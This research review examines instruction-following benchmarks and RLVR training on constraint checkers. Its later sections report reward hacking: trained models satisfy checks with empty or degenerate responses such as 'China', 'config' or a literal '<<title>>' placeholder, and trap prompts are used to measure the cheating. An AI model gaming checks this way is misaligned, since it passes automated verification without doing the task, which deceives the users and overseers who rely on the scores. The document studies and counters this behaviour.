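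Faulty prompts affect this score more than they affect ordinary accuracy, because one bad prompt makes the whole item impossible to pass. If 0.5% of the prompts were faulty, scattered at random, about 5% of the items would be impossible. Dong and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to screen the prompts, and they point out that GPT-5's high score shows that most of them can be satisfied. Some of the 21.6% of items that GPT-5 failed could still be faulty.

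In a smaller experiment, the researchers varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 words, in steps of ten. Even a change from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail prompts it had passed. A developer who plans to use one fixed limit should therefore test that limit and a few nearby values, rather than rely on a general score for word limits.

### Constraints that models had not practised

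WISE and IFEval++ vary constraints that models may already have been trained on. Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFBench to test new ones. They collected constraints that people outside their team had tried with chatbots, and wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying. They kept only those that a short Python program could check, and deliberately included difficult ones.

IFBench attaches its constraints to real user requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. It uses requests that WildChat's creators had not released, so that models could not have seen them in training. In a two-step version, the user makes the request, gets an answer, and then asks the model to rewrite that answer to satisfy a constraint.

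In 2025, strong models scored far lower on IFBench than on IFEval. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was an exception, outscoring even the models that Pyatkin and colleagues had trained specifically to follow constraints. The researchers concluded that most models had *overfitted* to IFEval, meaning they had learned its constraint types without becoming equally good at others.

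At least one developer had trained on these types of constraint. NVIDIA generated training data from IFEval's list, according to the Nemotron-4 340B technical report, which Pyatkin and colleagues cite. But the new constraints could also just be harder. Keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions takes more planning than avoiding commas, and a model trained on neither would probably do worse on the ratio.

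### Overfitting or harder constraints?

Training experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues help distinguish between these explanations. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new constraint types for training and excluded all 58 of IFBench's types. They used RLVR to train an intermediate version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, on the new types and 5 to 25 of IFEval's.

Adding IFEval's constraint types to the training raised the IFEval score, which was highest when all 25 were included. The number of these types in training had much less effect on the IFBench score. Training on a benchmark's constraint types can therefore raise its score without a similar improvement on other benchmarks, as expected from overfitting.

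However, the models did learn something more general. The table shows the scores before and after training on constraint types that IFBench does not contain:

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, intermediate version | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | | 88.2% | | 54.1% |
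| Qwen2.5 7B, base model | | 87.8% | | 53.7% |

The researchers did not score the last two before training because they were *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. Tülu's IFBench score rose by 19 points, even though all 58 test types were new to it, but it still failed more than half of the prompts. Training removed about 59% of its failures on IFEval and 26% of those on IFBench. Either practice helped more with familiar constraints, or the new ones were harder to improve on.

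Large differences between training methods were also hard to see from IFEval scores alone. Another run from the same intermediate version of Tülu scored 89.7% on IFEval, 2.6 points behind the best Tülu run, but only 30.6% on IFBench, 14 points behind. The two models trained from base versions, which wrote out their reasoning before answering, scored lower than Tülu on IFEval but much higher on IFBench.

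These experiments show that overfitting to IFEval is possible and that a high IFEval score is a poor guide to performance on IFBench. They don't show how much of the commercial models' gap in 2025 came from overfitting, because outsiders don't know what those models were trained on. They also don't measure how hard the two sets of constraints would be for a model trained on neither. A fairer comparison would use new constraint types about as difficult as IFEval's, perhaps matched by how well people satisfy them under a time limit.

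The FlagEval report's prompts are a partial test for memorisation, because they are new but mostly use IFEval's constraint types. GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort scored 86.4% on them, about nine points below its IFEval score. Having memorised IFEval's prompts could explain the drop, but so could slightly harder new prompts or chance, since the margin of error with 57 prompts is about ±9 points. Memorised prompts account for at most a small part of the much larger gap on IFBench.

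Both explanations are probably right. Developers had good reason to train models on IFEval's 25 constraint types, and IFBench uses constraints chosen to be difficult. "Does not generalise" is therefore too strong a description of a model that scores 90% on IFEval and 45% on IFBench.

### Current scores

By 2026 the gap between IFBench and IFEval scores had narrowed considerably. In November, the top three models on Artificial Analysis's IFBench leaderboard were Grok 4.3, Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, at about 83%. None of them comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The best IFEval scores have stayed in the mid-90s since 2025.

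LLM Stats, a site that collects results, listed the open model Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0% on IFEval in June 2026, the highest score of any open model there. The site's IFBench page lists it at 76.5%. The 18.5-point difference is too large to be sampling error alone, but the two scores may come from runs with different settings.

A higher IFBench score no longer shows that a model can follow constraints it wasn't trained on, because Pyatkin and colleagues published the constraints and checkers in 2025 and developers can now train on similar ones. The higher score may come from better general reasoning, from training on these types of constraints, or from both. The same was true of IFEval, an earlier benchmark.

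IFBench's own constraint types can still be very difficult in other settings. ComplexIF uses 54 of the 58 in its program-checked tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 14 models, satisfying every constraint in only 48.4% of the tasks. Qwen3.5-27B scored 22.3% without reasoning and 37.6% with it:

| Benchmark | Constraints per prompt | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1 to 3 | 95.0% |
| IFBench | 1 or 2 | 76.5% |
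| ComplexIF, with reasoning | 1 to 3, spread over a conversation | 37.6% |

Xu and colleagues found that adding constraints lowered scores much more than lengthening the conversation did. They detected no difference between conversations of four turns and ten, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones.

Even tasks with one constraint were hard, though, so combinations can't explain the whole drop. After the researchers filtered out unsolvable tasks, a few constraint types made up most of those left, so they removed many of these tasks to even out the mix. These types were probably easier, so the change would have lowered every model's score. A benchmark's score therefore depends on how often each constraint type appears, even if the checkers stay the same.

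### What a report of a score should state

Missing details can make two scores impossible to compare. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, notes that organisations publishing benchmark results often leave out the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The text being checked can also differ. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes an IFEval set-up that by default applies the checkers to a model's reasoning as well as its answer. The paper reports scores of 77.6% and 78.2% for two training methods, checking final answers only, and notes that an earlier published score for one of them is not comparable.

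Test sets with the same name can also differ in size. IFBench has 300 prompts in the original paper but 294 at Artificial Analysis and in a copy at Stanford's AIMS Lab. The scoring rule may differ too. According to LabIndex, an unofficial guide to benchmarks, the IFBench paper reports loose prompt-level accuracy, although its comparison of training methods uses strict scoring.

A useful report includes these details:

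| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version, number of prompts and how they were selected | The first 120 prompts of IFEval are not a random sample, and a repaired version removes impossible items |
| Prompt-level or instruction-level accuracy, strict or loose | The two levels were 10.5 points apart for one model on IFEval |
| The text that was checked, and how many responses were empty or cut off | Reasoning text can break a constraint that the answer satisfies |
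| Exact model version, reasoning effort, temperature and token limit | On FlagEval's 57 prompts, GPT-5 ranged from 70.2% with minimal reasoning to 88.6% with high reasoning |
| Number of runs and how they were combined | An average of five runs differs from a requirement to pass all five |
| Margin of error and the verdict for each prompt | Other researchers can compare two models on the same prompts |
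| The wording of each constraint, with results for alternatives | Wording changed average scores by up to 30 points in WISE |
| Checker version and error rates from an audit | Sampling margins don't include checker errors |
| Judge model and prompt, if any | In ComplexIF, changing the judge moved scores by 5 to 9 points, though the ranking stayed nearly the same |
| Any training on the same constraint types | A high score may reflect practice on those types |

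Much of this fits into a few lines. A report on an imaginary model might read: "The model scored 81.3% prompt-level strict accuracy on all 541 IFEval prompts (440 passed, 95% margin ±3.3 points). We ran it once at temperature 0, with reasoning off and a limit of 4,096 tokens. We checked the complete visible answer. Two responses reached the limit, and we counted them as failures. The training data included 12 of the 25 constraint types." The checker's version number and a link to the saved responses and verdicts would let someone else recalculate the score.

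## Responses that satisfy the constraint but do not answer the request

Even a checker that applies its constraint correctly can pass a useless response. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues published an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model. The constraint required exactly five numbers, and the model's entire response, "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", passed. LLM judges rated its quality 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

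The researchers ran the same comparison on several frontier models, giving them IFBench's requests with and without the constraints. IFBench's checkers measured constraint satisfaction. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated how well the responses answered the requests, and their ratings were averaged. All the models answered well without a constraint and worse with one. Quality fell most for the models that satisfied the most constraints, so a higher IFBench score tended to go with worse answers.

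Comparing different companies' models doesn't show what causes this pattern. OLMo 3, a family of open models, gives better evidence because its developers released versions from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later version satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers. But the RLVR stage also covered other tasks, so training on constraints may not be the only cause.

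### How training on checkers can produce such responses

When the reward comes from constraint checkers, RLVR repeats these steps over thousands of prompts:

1. The model writes several responses to one prompt, for example eight or 16.
2. The checkers test each response, and its reward depends on how many constraints it satisfies.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
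4. It adjusts the model to make the above-average responses more likely and the others less likely.

None of these steps measures whether a response answers the request. Short responses also have an advantage under many constraints. Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of breaking a rule such as a ban on commas. A ten-sentence answer then passes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), while a one-sentence answer passes 95% of the time. Training will therefore tend to shorten responses, even when the prompts don't ask for short ones.

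A model that satisfies the constraint without answering the request is *reward hacking*, which means earning more reward without getting better at the task the reward was meant to represent. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A prompt asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`, and the model returns the literal text `<<title>>`. IFEval's title checker would pass this response.

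Pyatkin and colleagues saw the effect in Tülu 3 8B. The training that raised its IFEval score by 11 points also lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3. In AlpacaEval 2, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model. Scores for school maths and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so the model probably kept most of its knowledge but gave worse open-ended answers.

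In an extreme case, the prompt contained a maths problem about a flower shop. The constraints required at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The model wrote the keywords in bold over and over and didn't solve the problem.

Yoon and colleagues repeated the training with five model set-ups: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. On average, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell most on constraints about individual words, such as a limit on repeating any word. Responses to those prompts also became much shorter.

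Goldstein and colleagues measured how much Qwen2.5-7B's responses shortened as they trained it on the training constraints released with IFBench. The median response to their validation prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 after 390. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911, with no word used more than four times, the model wrote only "China" and received the full reward.

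### Adding a reward model's score

One remedy is to reward quality as well. Pyatkin and colleagues used a *reward model*, which learns from examples of preferred and rejected responses to predict how good a response is. If V is the reward from the checkers and S is the reward model's score, the combined rule is:

```
reward = V + 1      if V > 0 and S > 7
reward = V − 0.5    if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
reward = V          if V ≤ 0
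```

The threshold of 7 is close to this reward model's average score. If one satisfied constraint gives V = 1, a response that passes gets a reward of 2 if it scores above the threshold and 0.5 if it doesn't, while a response that fails gets 0. An empty response that passes therefore gets a higher reward than an excellent answer that fails because of one extra comma.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
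|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5 |
| Checkers only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3 |
| Checkers and reward model | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6 |

Adding the reward model prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but the trained model gained less than half as much on IFEval, and about a quarter as much on IFBench, as it did without the reward model. The combined run's scores come from step 1,100, while the team's runs often lasted about 2,000 steps, so shorter training may explain part of the difference. The method also requires running a second model throughout training.

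Guo and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which a response earns a reward only if it passes every check, including a language model's check that it does what the user wanted. To measure reward hacking, they wrote trap prompts designed to make a model copy a placeholder, produce dummy list items or repeat a word pointlessly. Results on these prompts don't affect the reward, so the model isn't rewarded for learning to avoid the traps.

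With the intent check, the share of trap prompts on which the model cheated fell from 14.53% to 7.60%. When only programmatic checks supplied the reward, that share peaked at 65.74%. Training without the intent check produced an IFEval score of 90.0% along with a high rate of cheating, so the benchmark score did not reveal the cheating. The traps detect only tricks the researchers anticipated, so the true rate could be higher.

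### CALIF's likelihood range

Yoon and colleagues wanted to protect quality without a second model. They derive their method, CALIF, from Bayes' rule. If x is the request, c the constraint and y a response, then:

```
p(y | x, c) = p(c | x, y) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)
```

The left side is the probability of the response given both the request and the constraint. On the right, p(c | x, y) is the probability that the response satisfies the constraint, and p(y | x) is the probability of the response given the request alone. The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best. After taking logarithms, the best response is the one that maximises:

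```
log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x)
```

If a checker gives a definite pass or fail on whether a response satisfies the constraint, the best response is the most probable answer to the request among those that pass. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards passing the check and ignores how probable the response is as an answer to the request.

To estimate the second term, CALIF uses a copy of the model from before RLVR. It gives this copy the request without the constraint and calculates ℓ, the average log-probability the copy assigns to the response's tokens. For example, one prompt asks for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. The original model's explanation had an ℓ of −1.25, or a typical probability of about 29% per token. After ordinary RLVR, the model wrote one sentence about objects moving close to the speed of light,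 followed by "Every sentence ends with an emoji." That response had an ℓ of −5.05, or about 0.6% per token.

Rewarding a high ℓ alone doesn't work, because repetitive text is very predictable. When the researchers tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, ℓ rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses became highly repetitive, and their average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens.

CALIF therefore rewards a limited range of ℓ. Before training, the original model writes one response with the constraint and one without it. Their values, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, set the lower and upper limits:

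```
reward = V          if ℓ < ℓ₀
reward = V + 0.1    if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and V > 0
reward = 0          otherwise
```

A response below the range receives the checkers' reward but no bonus, because it may answer the request less well than the original model did. A response above the range receives nothing, because it may be repetitive. If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, there is no bonus, and responses up to ℓ₁ receive V.

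| Average of five set-ups | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Checkers only | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

CALIF kept quality at its original level but achieved only about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction. It still did better than a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. On Qwen3-1.7B, training with a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.22% to 23.00%, while CALIF reached 28.78% with about the same quality.

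The improvement also carried over to AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which test content as well as form. CALIF beat the original model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on checkers alone did so in only 14.

CALIF adds little computation because it needs at most one extra pass through a model that is usually kept in memory during training anyway. Its main weakness is that it assumes a probable answer is a good one. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this, and if the original model answers a request badly, CALIF will tend to preserve the bad answer.

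When a larger LLM judged Tülu 3 8B's responses during training, quality was slightly higher than with CALIF (5.43 compared with 5.23), but constraint satisfaction was lower (26.89% compared with 29.78%). The judge had an advantage on quality because its instructions were the same ones the researchers used to measure it.

### Checking the content of each section

LIFT-Bench, by Goldstein and colleagues, tests the content of an answer as well as its form. In a typical prompt, the model has to write a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships from a supplied outline. The history section must trace the tournament's origins, explain its importance to the sport, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Code checks the keyword and the language. An LLM judge sees only that section and checks the two content requirements separately.

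Following the outline counts for 10% of the score. All the other constraints count for 90%, including keyword counts, languages and others that code can check. The researchers write that a response with perfect formatting and no meaningful content scores close to zero, but this doesn't follow from their formula. If half of the constraints in the 90% concern content, a response that fails all of those and satisfies everything else scores 0.55 out of 1. Giving the content constraints a separate and larger weight would fix this.

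The judge is also lenient. On 305 cases with human labels, it accepted 221 of the 227 passages that satisfied their constraint, but also 45 of the 78 that didn't. Its F1 score, averaged over satisfied and violated constraints, was 0.73. Judging one section at a time helps, since the judge accepted 68 of those 78 violations when it had the whole document and the full prompt.

The benchmark also includes prompts without an outline, in which every constraint applies to the whole document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on prompts with an outline and 0.71 on prompts without one. The difference remained among prompts with ten or fewer constraints. A rule such as "write in capital letters" is probably harder to keep for a whole document than for one section. The judge's leniency with long texts can't explain the lower score, since it would raise it. A high score on prompts with an outline is therefore weak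 evidence that a model can follow rules for a whole document.

Training with this scoring prevented the collapse into very short answers. The table compares it with training on the constraints released with IFBench, using Qwen2.5-7B:

| Benchmark | Before training | IFBench's training constraints | LIFT's training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
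| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |

LIFT's training set nearly doubled the model's score on LIFT-Bench but raised its scores on the other benchmarks by only about one point. The model did not learn to reward hack, but it also learned little about the unusual constraints in IFBench. A developer who needs both would probably have to combine the two kinds of training data, and would then have to check for short answers again.

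### Does the constraint leave room for a good answer?

Following a constraint may sometimes make a response worse. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word has to start with the next letter of the alphabet. A sentence written this way is unlikely to be the best summary of any text.

Some IFBench constraints forbid an answer. One requires the model to repeat the request with a different first word and adds "do not answer the actual request!" Another requires it to output one fixed sentence and ignore everything else. A third requires it to copy part of the text. A model that obeys any of these should pass the constraint check but will get a very low quality rating. The annotators who checked IFBench's prompts for conflicts evidently allowed these constraints.

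Prompts with these three constraint types can explain only part of the drop in quality. The three types are about 5% of the 58 in IFBench. If they appear in the same share of prompts, and responses to those prompts score eight points lower in quality, the average falls by about 0.4 points. In the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, training on checkers lowered the average by 1.55 points.

In the same experiments, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts where a model satisfied the constraint both before and after training. The original model had given a better answer under the same constraint, so the constraint can't have forced the worse one. For example, one prompt asked what a piece of Python code does and allowed no word to appear more than five times. The original model explained the code in three sentences, passed, and got 7 out of 10 for quality. After training on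 checkers, the model answered "config", which also passed but got 1.

Quality fell further, by 2.05 points, on prompts where the model failed before training and passed afterwards. Following the constraint may itself explain some of this drop, but in at least one case it doesn't. A prompt asked for definitions of four musical forms, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The model trained on checkers passed by listing the four names without defining them. The CALIF version also passed, and it put a definition after each marker.

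With CALIF, quality fell by only 0.28 points on prompts that went from fail to pass. But CALIF turned fewer failures into passes, and those prompts may have had easier constraints, so the small drop doesn't prove that satisfying a constraint barely lowers quality.

Models can also write worse responses when a constraint still allows many good ones. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added trivial bans, such as on commas or the word "the", to 40 requests for explanations and advice. An LLM judge compared the responses with and without the ban and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. Across seven models, the bans lowered these ratings by 17% to 48%.

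The researchers then had three of the models answer without the ban and rewrite their answers to satisfy it. Llama-3.1-8B's rewritten answers were 96% as long as its unrestricted ones, compared with 49% when it had to follow the ban from the start. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 59% and 13%. These results suggest that the models could have written much fuller answers under the same bans, although length doesn't measure quality. Users can also try this method without training the model, but it requires generating two responses.

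Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, made sure that a correct answer could meet the constraints. They took problems that a model had solved, extracted five constraints from each correct solution, such as its length, its method and some of its words, and gave the model each problem again with those constraints. Of 200 constraints checked, 195 matched the original solutions.

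Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96.7% of the maths problems, 92.6% of the coding problems and 85.0% of the questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini solved 94.3% of its maths problems again but only 50.8% of its coding problems.

Some of this loss would have happened without constraints. When the researchers only reworded the maths problems to match the length of the constrained versions, six models solved 93% to 98% of the problems they had solved before. With constraints, the same models solved 87% to 91%. The constraints themselves therefore lowered the share of maths problems solved by about three to eight percentage points. The researchers didn't report this comparison for code, where the losses were largest.

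### Can LLM judges measure the loss?

The quality ratings may be biased against some constrained responses. In the IFBench comparisons, the judges saw the request without its constraint and were told to consider depth and creativity. If a user asks for each word on a new line, a judge may therefore mark down a compliant response for its strange layout. For constraints of this kind, the measured drop in quality between responses without and with a constraint is probably too large. The 1.26-point fall is more reliable, because the responses before and after training satisfied the same constraint and the judge did not see it in either case.

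Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also had ten evaluators with scientific or technical training compare responses without knowing which prompts had contained a ban. When there was a ban, their ratings of thoroughness fell by 17.4% for Mistral-7B, 27.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 46.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, close to the LLM judges' results. Ratings for coverage, correctness and helpfulness fell more than those for readability and concision, so the evaluators were objecting to more than an odd style. The tests by Qi and colleagues measure whether the model still solves the problem, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of style.

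Judges can also underestimate the loss. When GPT-4o mini rated Llama-3.1-8B's responses one at a time, the bans appeared to lower overall quality by 3.5%. When it compared responses with and without the bans side by side, its ratings of thoroughness fell by 23.4%. The two figures measure slightly different things, and side-by-side rating may exaggerate differences, but a judge given only a short, correct answer can easily miss what was left out.

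Yoon and colleagues mostly rated responses one at a time, but they also had GPT-5.6 Sol compare CALIF's responses with those of a model trained on checkers alone. They showed it each pair in both orders so that the order would not affect the result. CALIF won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons, lost 222 and tied the rest.

A benchmark builder can reduce these problems by showing the judge both the request and the constraint and asking how well the response answers the request within that limit. The judge should also see a good response that satisfies the same constraint, so that it can notice missing content. The builder should exclude prompts that forbid an answer from the quality average. People can then rate a sample of the responses that passed, since the constraint score does not reflect their other faults.
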